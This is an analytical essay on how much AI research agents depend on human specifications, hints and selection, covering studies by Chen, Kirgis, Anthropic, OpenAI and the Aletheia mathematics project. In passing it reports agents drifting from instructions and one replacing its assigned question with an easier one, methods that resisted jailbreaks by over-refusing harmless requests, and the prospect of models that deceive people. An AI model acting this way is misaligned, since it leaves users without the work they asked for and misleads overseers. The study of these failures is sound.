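Anthropic gives no success rate for the widest task. It reports that Claude's judgement in choosing goals still has large gaps, in both engineering and research. Its staff's sessions provide some evidence on Claude's choice of the next step within an investigation, but a person had already decided what to investigate.

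### When people supply the measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how much agents can achieve when given a carefully built measure of success. An alignment failure is model behavior that developers don't want, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy) or complying with a harmful request disguised as role-play (a jailbreak). Chen and colleagues chose ten failures and, for each, had five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix it in a small open model. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score.

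Each agent started with a written briefing that defined the failure as a specific behaviour. The briefing named three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, with the model's current score on each and a line of advice on improving it. For one test of whether a model invents facts, the advice was that the model should answer using only what the passage states. This describes the desired behaviour but leaves the agent to work out how to train it. The briefing also mentioned a further, secret benchmark and set hard rules, including bans on training with benchmark data and on copying answers from a stronger model.

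The scoring rule contained a good deal of thought. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measure the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* shares of the gap closed and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. Agents therefore couldn't succeed by closing the whole gap on the easiest benchmark alone.

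People also made sure each task was feasible by inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every candidate benchmark. They excluded any pairing of model and failure where the model scored above 0.9, because too little would be left to fix, or below 0.05, because the model might be unable to do the task. From the rest, they chose the model with the most room to improve.

With all this in place, the agents' top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored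 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and draw a more modest conclusion, describing a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

Their experiments also suggest that proposing a method adds little once people have supplied a good measure. In 30 runs, agents given one researcher's idea as a starting point did about as well as agents in 30 runs without one. Giving five agents five different ideas didn't help either, because within about 20 attempts those teams were no more varied than the others.

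The agents still drew on human ideas. Agents in both groups could read a survey of published methods, which other agents had compiled from papers written largely by people. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on the same published approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey, the best result on sycophancy fell from 29.4% of the gap to 20.7%, though they did only one run of each kind. But agents can reuse the literature in another run without extra human work, so relying on it doesn't limit how much research they can do.

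Changing the measure had a much larger effect. One team was given a single benchmark to improve on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an AI system reads. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team never saw, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but on average their best methods made almost no difference to the others. By choosing several different benchmarks, people had steered the agents away from a fix that works on only one.

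The jailbreak experiment also shows how a measure can rule out an approach that people already know is a dead end. A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing nearly everything, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%. Without this check, the agents would have appeared much more successful, and the top-scoring model might have been useless.

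Limits on method can also make an agent look worse. On sycophancy, agents with a free choice of method closed 26.4% of the gap at best. When Chen and colleagues allowed agents only to train the model to imitate example answers, the agents reached 6.0% with public data and 4.5% when they could also write their own examples. Allowing one more technique, which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, raised the result to 18.7%. The agents with a free choice found a good approach themselves. If the briefing had prescribed that approach, the final score could have been the same, so the score alone doesn't show who chose the method.

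### When the question has no benchmark

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8, the same model, two questions that nobody could score automatically. They class autoresearch and Anthropic's weak-supervision project as verifiable tasks, because an automatic score determines whether the agents have succeeded. To test more open-ended research, they developed what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the result as a conference submission. Neither the paper nor the answer is online, so the agent can't look up either.

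The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to run the model, plus graphics processors and web access. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times: they repaired a software bug, granted the extension, and asked for a more readable draft. None of these interventions supplied a research idea.

The specifications were still fairly detailed. One question was whether people can break down, measure and control a language model's persona (its stable pattern of behaviour) by changing the model's weights. Its specification required a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test on a behaviour the agent hadn't trained for. It also listed the weaknesses of existing approaches, including activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs.

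The other question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that could detect, without access to the correct answers, when such a model becomes less accurate because the incoming data have changed. The authors explained that many existing detectors also react to harmless changes, and they listed four features of these models that a detector could use. Kirgis and colleagues write that the authors gave no hints about promising paths. Nobody named a method, but four features to exploit are still a lot of guidance. It may not have been good guidance, since Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the result, wrote that in his experience the internal signals the agent tried don't work.

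The authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented machines, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but their later decisions were much worse. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. The tables agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then in effect replaced its question with one it could answer, writing a paper that argued no detector using the model's internals could do better. Nguyen compared this to a "proof by example".

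Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to poor judgement about what is publishable, uncreative responses to problems, an unwillingness to start again, poor awareness of time and money, and a tendency to drift from instructions. They repeated the task on tables with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar problems. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and began testing its main idea at scale only after spending most of the money.

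The agents did have a measure of success, which was the conference's review form as applied by an AI reviewer. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A verdict of "weak reject" is much less useful to an agent than a benchmark score, because it can stay the same through many real improvements. Chen and colleagues' agents, by contrast, could see after each experiment whether their score had gone up.

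The personas paper shows that a specification can also omit something the task needs. The authors asked for changes to the model's weights because they considered activation steering flawed. The agent compared the two approaches fairly and found no advantage for changing weights. David Africa, one of the authors, criticised the agent's paper for failing to explain what the weight-based approach was good for. He added in a side comment that it missed the point of the authors' own paper, which was partly to create a space that people could search when training future personas. The specification doesn't mention that purpose. A colleague in the same office could have asked about it, which put the agent at some disadvantage, but this hardly explains its poor choice of data or its unclear writing.

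Two rejected papers are weak evidence about AI research in general. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they disclose this. Still, the reviews are public, and neither paper was close to acceptance.

The same model succeeded in Chen and colleagues' study, which had a benchmark, and failed in Kirgis and colleagues' study, which did not. The benchmark probably explains part of this difference, but the studies also set different standards. Chen and colleagues' agents had to beat an untrained model and some untested ideas, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. Chen and colleagues also ran five agents at a time, which shared their results over many short experiments.

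### Do human scientists need assignments too?

Human scientists also work on assigned problems, as doctoral students do when a supervisor chooses the problem. By this argument, a task specification written by a person can't disqualify an AI run from counting as autonomous either.

The argument is right about judging the work itself, but it doesn't show that research could continue without people, because the student's supervisor is also a human scientist. The relevant comparison is between all the scientists and all the agents. Human scientists as a group supply their own questions, even if many of them never choose one, while AI agents as a group don't if people write the specification for every run.

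This seems to be roughly the situation at OpenAI. Between January and August 2026, its agents' output grew in every category of research work, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. That share also depends on what researchers ask agents to do, so agents might be better at planning than it suggests if researchers rarely ask them to plan.

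A self-sustaining process has to write its next specification as well as complete the current one. Suppose that each completed task leads, on average, to *m* further useful tasks that the agents both specify and complete themselves. If *m* is below 1, a single human specification eventually produces an average of

1 / (1 − *m*)

completed tasks, including the original, before the chain dies out. That is 2 tasks if *m* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 50 if it is 0.98. Above 1, the chain can continue indefinitely. People could therefore be writing only one specification in 50 and still be necessary. The word "useful" is essential here, because an agent can always invent another task by changing a setting from 0.1 to 0.2.

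Useful tasks may not be hard to find. If AI research is mostly scaling something up and fixing what breaks, as Anthropic argues, then each failure is the next problem to solve and often provides the measure of success, as it did with the crashing training jobs. Agents could do a lot of research this way before they needed anyone to judge what matters.

But this only works for problems that people or agents notice, and a model that has learned to deceive people is less obvious than a crash. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models. In those cases, their agents would have no score to improve. They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of models will have, and building software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test. Both would shift some of the specification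 writing to AI.

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and an AI auditor scored the resulting model by inventing its own scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. People no longer had to write the individual test questions, but they still chose the ten kinds of failure and told the auditor what to look for.

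### Shortening the specification

An evaluator can measure how much a result depends on the specification by shortening the specification in steps and recording when the success rate drops sharply. For the training script, the agent would first receive everything, including advice and known dead ends. The next runs would omit the advice and dead ends. In later runs, the agent would also have to find its own starting code and divide up a total budget. Then the evaluator would withhold the measure of success and say only that the model should get better. Finally, the evaluator would broaden the instruction to "make training cheaper" and then to "decide what to work on next".

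The model, the scaffolding and the total computing power should stay the same, and each step needs several runs because results vary. As long as the question stays the same, the evaluator can score every run with the original measure, even when the agent doesn't know what it is. This doesn't work for the two widest instructions, because an agent might reasonably choose a project unrelated to the script. Experts would have to judge whether the result was worth having, preferably without knowing which instructions the agent had received. Using unpublished problems, as Kirgis and colleagues did, would also help by preventing the agent from finding the missing parts on the web.

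The order of removal matters because one part can reveal another. For example, a script that prints its loss after every run largely reveals the measure, so withholding the measure would change little until the script was removed too. The evaluator should try more than one order before attributing the collapse to any single part.

If the agents stop succeeding when the advice is removed, people were supplying much of the method. If they fail only once the measure is removed too, they can search well but can't tell what is worth finding. The two studies suggest that Claude Opus 4.8 would fail at about the point where the measure is removed, although neither tested it directly. If an agent still did good work when told to "decide what to work on next", that would be strong evidence that it didn't need people to choose its work, at least in that case.

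The evaluator should also record how long people spent arriving at each version, because a short specification can take a lot of work. The question about tables fits in a paragraph, but the people who wrote it for the agent had already spent months on the problem. If every new question takes that long, shortening the instructions won't do much to reduce human involvement in the research.

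## Steering and hints during a run

Shortening a specification can show how much an agent depends on it, but only if people don't supply the missing parts during the run. Some messages, such as permission to install a program, have no bearing on the research, so an evaluator has to look at what each message gave the agent to find out whether it could have done the work alone.

### What an intervention carries

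The table sorts interventions into five types. The examples come from an imaginary run in which an agent tries to make a small language model cheaper to train.

| Type | Example | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | "Yes, start the next experiment." | Authority to go ahead |
| Repair | A technician replaces a failed disk. | Working tools |
| Correction | "Your cost figure leaves out the runs that crashed." | Knowledge that a step is wrong, and often where |
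| Change of direction | "Stop working on speed and reduce memory use." | A new or altered task |
| Hint | "Try a smaller vocabulary." | Part of the solution |

The types overlap, since a correction is usually also a hint, but corrections vary a lot in how much they help. If a person says only "Something is off in your results," the agent still has to find the mistake, whereas the correction in the table identifies it.

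A change of direction can also be a hint. If the company has run short of memory, the message in the table only replaces one task with another, so it is a late task specification. If the person could see that the work on speed was failing, the same message is a hint, because it saves the agent from continuing with that work. A reader can't tell from a log of messages which it was unless people also record why they sent them.

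Approving an agent's proposals gives it no information about the solution unless the person rejects some of them. If an agent proposes five experiments and an expert approves only the fourth, the agent learns which one the expert thinks is worth running.

Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times. The software repair and the extra day were clearly harmless. The request for a more readable draft was a correction, and it told the agents something about what reviewers would dislike.

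Repairs are probably the easiest type of human involvement for agents to take over. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main technical support channels also declined. Staff say that coding agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research systems. Some of this evidence is anecdotal, but software faults during a run may soon not need a human technician, though a person may still have to notice the fault and hand it to an agent.

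### Why the number of interventions misleads

Suppose that an agent faces eight research directions, only one of which will work, and has no reason to prefer any of them. A person who knows the field writes "try the fifth one". Information theory measures what this message carries, in bits, as

−log₂(*p*)

where *p* is the probability, before the message, that the fifth direction was the right one. Here *p* is 1/8, so the message carries 3 bits. That is as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions that each halve the number of directions left. In another run, the agent asks for permission twenty times and the person always says yes, as the agent knew they would. Each reply had a probability of 1, so all twenty together carry 0 bits. Anyone who counted interventions would conclude that this run had twenty times as much human help.

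The value of a three-bit hint depends on the task. If each of the eight directions takes an hour to try and the agent can tell whether it worked, the agent needs an average of 4.5 attempts without the hint, so the hint saves three and a half hours on average. If each direction takes a month and the budget covers only one, the same hint raises the chance of success from 12.5% to 100%.

Very short replies can also add up to substantial help. If a person who knows the right direction answers only yes or no, an agent with eight candidates can identify it in three questions, by asking whether it is among the first four and then halving the remaining list twice more. A rule that forbids suggestions but allows people to say "right" or "wrong" could therefore let them convey the whole solution.

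The number of bits in a hint doesn't show how much the hint matters, since picking one of eight colours for a chart also takes three bits. Real research questions also don't come with a list of eight equally likely directions, but an evaluator can roughly estimate the number of bits by restarting the agent many times from just before the hint and counting how often it takes the suggested direction by itself. If it does so in 5 of 40 restarts, the hint carried about 3 bits. If it does so in 36 of 40, the hint carried about 0.15 bits, because the agent would probably have taken that direction anyway.

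### Who makes the decisions in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each one as planning or execution, and attributed it to Claude or to the person. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

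Counting messages understates the person's involvement. In a typical session, the person writes about four prompts, and Claude responds to each with around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. By that count the person does less than a tenth of the work, but they make most of the choices about what work to do.

The number of actions an agent takes per prompt partly reflects its autonomy and partly reflects its user's expertise. Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when people made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. But a prompt from someone who seemed to be a novice at the task led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Experts give more precise directions, which may be why the agent can do more with each prompt.

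Expertise also made a difference when a session ran into trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if the classifier judged it successful and also found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' troubled sessions ended in verified success 4% of the time and experts' 15%, even when Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks and users. However, Claude rated people's expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Someone whose session happened to go well may therefore look more expert, so these figures may overstate how much good steering helps.

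These figures are also only indirect evidence about AI research. Most of the sessions involved general software work, and a choice of what to investigate counted the same as any smaller planning decision. Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, where nobody takes turns with the agent, which is a substantial share of activity. So the 70% describes how people and Claude divide decisions when a person is there. Claude might have made many of those decisions equally well without the person.

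### How often OpenAI's agents succeed alone

OpenAI's September report comes closer to AI research, but its main figure on steering is also a count. Over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had at least one intervention, a term the company doesn't define. A single "yes, go on" may count the same as a day of detailed advice. Agents could therefore have completed anywhere from under half of those tasks alone, if every intervention was essential, to all of them, if every intervention was a routine approval. The true share is probably well below the upper limit, because OpenAI also writes that agents need "significant human steering" to succeed, especially on complex tasks.

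In November, OpenAI estimated more directly how often agents complete tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* takes "on their own" to mean without human intervention. If that is right, some of the other 65% of the longer tasks presumably succeeded after a person stepped in.

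The rates vary widely with the kind of work. Three of the figures in the table come from OpenAI, and the other two come from a Russian news report on the same research, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
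| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. Agents seem to do best at monitoring or explaining things and worst at building things that other people's work will rely on. Monitoring may also be easy to complete alone because a healthy training run often needs no intervention.

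This variation makes it hard to tell how much the agents improved, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. OpenAI warns that such changes could explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose researchers gave agents only monitoring and inference-code tasks, in equal numbers, and the success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code. The overall success rate would be 52%. If researchers then delegated four monitoring tasks for every inference-code task, it would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

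The notable growth in agents' output up to August was in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at the top of the table, which is some sign of a shift like this. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the average. The largest gap in the table is 54 percentage points, so a change of mix could explain the whole 23-point rise only if about 43% of all tasks moved from the hardest kind to the easiest. That seems too much for seven months, so the agents probably did get better.

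How OpenAI judges success also matters. The AI classifier behind its September figures skipped tasks with uncertain outcomes, and the chart of success rates left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Open-ended research is the work least likely to have a clear outcome, so the September rates mostly describe tasks that somebody could check. The technology commentator Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI had changed its method by November, so the November rates don't simply extend the September ones.

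The measured rates could be too low, since researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes fail. They could also be too high, since TechRadar reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of human correction. If a person makes that correction after the session ends, it isn't an intervention in the run, and a classifier that reads only the session would record an unaided success.

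Naam, who thinks that influential forecasts greatly overestimate AI's abilities, adjusts OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for bad tasks and broken tools. Even then, the agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. The figure for Google's agents is about nine minutes. If these estimates are right, an agent working alone still fails at one in five tasks that a person could finish in a quarter of an hour, and someone has to identify the failures.

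### Correction as part of the method

Researchers have good reason to keep checking on agents that fail often. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, includes such checks in its definition of autonomy. The guide describes five levels, from 0 (no AI) to 4 (AI as "research associate"). At level 3, a person reviews each piece of work and assigns the next. At level 4, the agent runs experiments in a loop for hours or days, recording the results in a report and updating its own to-do list. The researcher reads the report from time to time, adjusts the priorities and refines the plan while the agent keeps working. Zimmer and colleagues call this review and correction "an integral part" of level 4, the highest level.

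Zimmer and colleagues argue that researchers rarely pursue one objective fixed from the start, because surprising results lead them to reformulate their questions. An agent may also stay with an unproductive direction for too long, especially if its plan lacks detail. It can only partly check its own proofs and programs, and it can't guarantee that an idea is new. Zimmer and colleagues believe that mathematical research can't be fully automated, but they decline to speculate about whether this will change.

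This is good advice for a working researcher, who can avoid days of wasted computing by spending an hour reading a report. It is less useful for judging whether people are necessary. Level 4 would include both a laboratory where the agents would fail without daily correction and one where correction only makes them a little faster.

The longest session that Zimmer and colleagues report ran for over 20 hours without human intervention, with the agent sending experiments to several machines. Its length is not strong evidence that correction is optional, because elapsed time is a poor guide to how much an agent decided alone. Their screenshot of a session more than eight hours in shows six training runs in progress while the agent waits for a status check, and waiting takes no judgement. In their usual workflow, the researcher also answers the agent's questions and approves its plan before the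 autonomous part begins.

Checking is especially hard to separate from helping in mathematics. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, consists of research-level questions that mathematicians came across in their own work and hadn't published. Zimmer and colleagues write that Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, solved several of these questions within weeks. They also credit it with resolving open problems posed by Paul Erdős "with minimal human intervention".

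"Minimal" human involvement could mean tidying the formatting of a proof, or reading a draft and replying "the third lemma is false". That five-word reply could save weeks of work, and anyone expert enough to check the proof could send it. To compare two entrants in a challenge like this, readers would need to know whether an expert read any drafts before the final one, what the expert told the system, and how many attempts each entrant made. Ideally, entrants would publish every message, but even a complete transcript can't show what the system would have done without the help.

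### Replaying a run without its hints

An evaluator can find out whether the agent would have succeeded without hints by running it again. In an invented example, people gave the agent hints in 50 runs, and 20 of them (40%) succeeded. Just before the first hint in each run, the software saved the agent's files, conversation, memory and remaining budget. The evaluator restarts all 50 runs from those points, withholds the hints and scores the results with the same grader. Only 8 succeed, so the agent's unaided success rate is 16%. Reporting 40% as the unaided rate would credit the agent with successes that depended on people.

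Because each run now has two results, the evaluator can also see where the hints mattered.

| | Succeeds without hints | Fails without hints |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with hints** | 7 | 13 |
| **Fails with hints** | 1 | 29 |

In 13 cases the agent succeeded only with hints, and in one case only without them. Some of these differences will be luck, because agents don't behave identically each time. But if hints made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur only about twice in a thousand such tests. The unaided success rate is less certain, because with 8 successes in 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 29%.

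The evaluator also has to include runs without hints. Suppose there were another 50 of these and 30 succeeded. Counting every success in all 100 runs gives a rate of 50%, which includes the help. Counting every hinted run as a failure gives 30%, which is too low because some would have succeeded anyway. Leaving out the hinted runs gives 60%, the highest figure, because people tend to step in when a run is going badly. Adding the 8 successes in the replays to the 30 in the runs without hints gives an unaided rate of 38%. OpenAI's 46% may likewise be somewhat too low if it treats every task with an intervention as a failure.

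If the agent had asked a question, "use your own judgement" is a reasonable standard reply to give in the replay. It also helps to run extra replays in which the person sends a message with no information, such as "check your plan before you continue". If that helps as much as the real hint did, the agent only needed a reminder, which a timer could send. The evaluator can separate the effects of different types of intervention by first withholding hints while still granting permissions and making repairs, then withholding repairs as well.

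A replay can put the agent in a worse position than if it had known from the start that it would work alone, because an agent that expects help may leave a hard problem for its user. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation avoids this disadvantage because the agent attempts the task alone first. Web pages and shared code may change between the original run and the replay. Replays of long runs are also expensive. Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent $3,000 for running the model, so 50 replays at that rate could cost up to $150,000, plus the cost of graphics processors.

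### When a rescue is harmless

Research could continue without people even if the unaided success rate is low, as long as something can reliably recognise a success, because the agent can keep trying. An agent that succeeds 16% of the time needs about 6 attempts for each success, compared with 2.5 at 40%. In that case the hints save computing power, and a company with enough of it could do without them.

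This only works if the agent has some chance of succeeding at every task. A 16% success rate could also mean that the agent always succeeds on 8 of the 50 tasks and never on the other 42, however many times it tries. The evaluator can distinguish these cases by replaying each task several times. If the agent had a 16% chance on each attempt at every task, it would fail ten times in a row on only about 17% of tasks. If it fails ten times in a row on 84% of them, people are supplying something that the agent lacks.

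Rescuing a single run is harmless if the rest of the research would have continued anyway. If one of four independent agents gets stuck and a person restarts it, the other three continue without help. According to Infobae, two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times in October. A repair can also be harmless if people only have to make it once, as when they correct a wrong file location in instructions that every later run will use.

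A stuck run is a different problem when later work depends on it, or when one fault stops every run at once. The upgrade that crashed Anthropic's training jobs was such a fault, and running many jobs in parallel did not protect against it. Claude found the cause only after an engineer gave it the problem. If nobody had, and no agent had been watching for crashes, the jobs could have kept failing.

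Such a rescue can be very rare and still be essential. Suppose each run builds on the one before, and 1% of runs stop for good unless a person steps in. The first 50 runs have a 61% chance of going through without help. If they do, a company might reasonably conclude that it no longer needs anyone on call. But the chance of getting through 500 runs without help is less than 1%.

The most direct way to test whether a stuck run needs human help is to leave it alone for a while, with someone still able to shut it down if it becomes dangerous. If another agent notices and restarts it by the next morning, human help would have saved only a night. If the run is still waiting for a reply a week later, that line of research has stopped without human help.

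## Human choice of which ideas and results to pursue

If a company has forty other runs under way and somebody can pick out the ones that worked, one stuck run does little harm. Readers can easily miss this selection in the record of a successful run, because the agent may have worked for days without a message from a person. The success can still depend on the selection, since nobody would have heard of that run if people hadn't chosen it from the rest.

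### Before, during and after a run

Suppose a team wants to make a small language model cheaper to train. Before the work starts, it selects three of its twelve ideas and gives them to an agent. Midway through, the agent reports that a smaller vocabulary and shorter training texts both look promising, and someone tells it to continue with the smaller vocabulary. At the end, the agent hands over nine results, and the team picks one to try on a larger model. People chose three times, but only the second choice, made during the run, was an intervention in it.

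Anthropic says its staff are still better than Claude at deciding which problems matter, noticing when an approach has reached a dead end, and judging which results to trust.

Scales of autonomy mostly concern the choice of question. King's scale runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 3, a system selects its own experiments, but people fix the question and the range of possible experiments. At level 4, it can pose subsidiary questions within a broad field, and at level 5 it can also identify important problems for itself. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model for mathematics and search, makes the same distinction between its top two levels. The team rated its own AI tools between the second and fourth of five levels, depending on the task, and saw more room for autonomy in operational work than in design.

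Even generous definitions of autonomy leave people many choices about what to pursue. At the highest level in Zimmer and colleagues' guide, the researcher arrives with an idea and an outline plan that covers approaches already tried and promising directions to explore, so a person has ruled out part of the search before the agent starts.

### How much one success shows

Choosing after the work has the most predictable effect on a claim of autonomy, because it follows from simple probability. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent runs is

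1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each run has a 5% chance of success, ten runs will produce at least one success 40% of the time, and forty runs will do so 87% of the time. If a company announces one good result without saying how many runs it made, readers can't tell whether its system nearly always works or fails 19 times out of 20.

Picking the run with the best score can also make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose forty runs each test a change that does nothing, so their scores differ only through luck in training. The best score will be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, which looks like a real gain. Repeating that run with a new random starting point would usually show that the gain was luck, and an agent can do that without help.

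People are harder to replace when someone has to judge whether a result is good. If 5% of 1,000 runs succeeded, an AI judge that accepts 80% of good results and 20% of bad ones would accept 40 good results and 190 bad ones.

| | Good results | Bad results |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 50 | 950 |
| AI judge accepts | 40 | 190 |
| AI judge rejects | 10 | 760 |

Of the 230 results that the judge accepts, only 40 are good, or about 17%. The judge raised that share from 5%, but bad results are so common that even a modest error rate lets through far more of them than good ones. If a person then reads all 230 and discards the 190 bad ones, only good work will be published. Readers may credit the system with it, although the system couldn't have picked out those 40 results itself.

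For 90% of the accepted results to be good, the judge would have to accept only about 0.5% of the bad ones. If its mistakes were independent, asking it three times and requiring three acceptances would raise the share of accepted results that are good to 77%, but it would also reject about half the good results. The same model, asked three times, will probably make many of the same mistakes.

The human contribution also depends on how much time and compute it takes to check a result. If a five-minute experiment can settle whether a result is real, an agent can check all 230 and needs no judgement to choose among them. If checking takes a training run so large that the company can do only one, an agent that picks at random from the judge's list has an 83% chance of being wrong. Karpathy's agent worked under the first condition, while deciding what goes into a company's next large model is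 closer to the second. Anthropic reports that its employees now produce far more ideas and tools with AI than the company can pursue, so the demand for judgement about which to choose may be growing.

Human judgement isn't a fixed standard. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, find that scientists' ratings of research ideas shift over time. An AI selector's choice that differs from a researcher's in March might therefore match the same researcher's choice in May.

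In an early example of selection, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at a machine learning conference in 2025. One received scores high enough for acceptance. Sakana's staff had picked the three they thought best from a larger number that the system generated, so the success rate across all the generated papers was presumably lower than one in three.

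### Aletheia and 700 open problems

Mathematics has better records of this kind. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects the problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks which are still open. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the answers.

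| Stage | Number | Who selected |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | Nobody. The agent tried every open problem. |
| Answers that might be correct | 212 | Aletheia's own verifier |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 | Mathematicians |
| Technically correct | 63 | Mathematicians |
| Correct and about the intended problem | 13 | Mathematicians, including outside experts |
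| Apparently new | 4 | The same people, after searching the literature |

The AI verifier narrowed 700 answers to 212. Of the 200 that people could grade, 68.5% were fundamentally flawed and only 6.5% were correct in a meaningful sense, compared with 17% in the invented example. The number of good answers the verifier rejected is unknown, because the human graders looked only at those it passed.

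People filtered the 212 answers in two rounds. Mathematicians who mostly weren't experts in the relevant fields quickly cut the list to 27, accepting that some of their judgements would be unreliable. Specialists then checked those 27 carefully and consulted others when they knew an answer was correct but not whether it was new. Fifty answers were valid proofs but did not address the intended problem, often because the problem as written had a trivial solution that wouldn't have interested Erdős.

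The literature search took the longest. The team once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as people found earlier proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, uses an older count of five. It also explains that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate, because the 13 include problems that Aletheia only found to be solved already, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 were open.

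Feng, Trinh and colleagues give each of the 13 results one of four labels:

- "Autonomous Resolution" covers two problems for which Aletheia found what seems to be the first correct solution.
- "Partial AI Solution" covers two more where it answered only one part of the question.
- "Independent Rediscovery" covers four correct solutions that people later found in the literature.
- "Literature Identification" covers five problems for which Aletheia located an existing solution.

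In the first label, "autonomous" refers to who found the argument, not to who picked it out from 212 candidates. The paper's title more accurately calls the project semi-autonomous. This distinction is easily lost. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with autonomously solving four open problems in a study of 700, but doesn't mention that humans filtered the candidates or that two of the four solutions were partial.

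Selection directly affected one of the two full solutions. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought one step was not rigorous enough, and they still disagreed after discussing it. The team therefore printed the answer from another run, which it had made for a separate comparison on problems Aletheia had already got right. The change was reasonable, and the team published both outputs, but a reader who saw only the printed solution would think it came from the first attempt.

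The four new results are also modest. In the team's view, none would make a research paper on its own, and some are at the level of student exercises for anyone who knows the literature. Aletheia has also contributed to more substantial work. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a news summary, reports that researchers had used it in six papers, of which two were essentially all its own work, two were shared and two were mostly human. But people chose which results to write up, so these figures don't mean that Aletheia can produce a paper on its own a third of the time.

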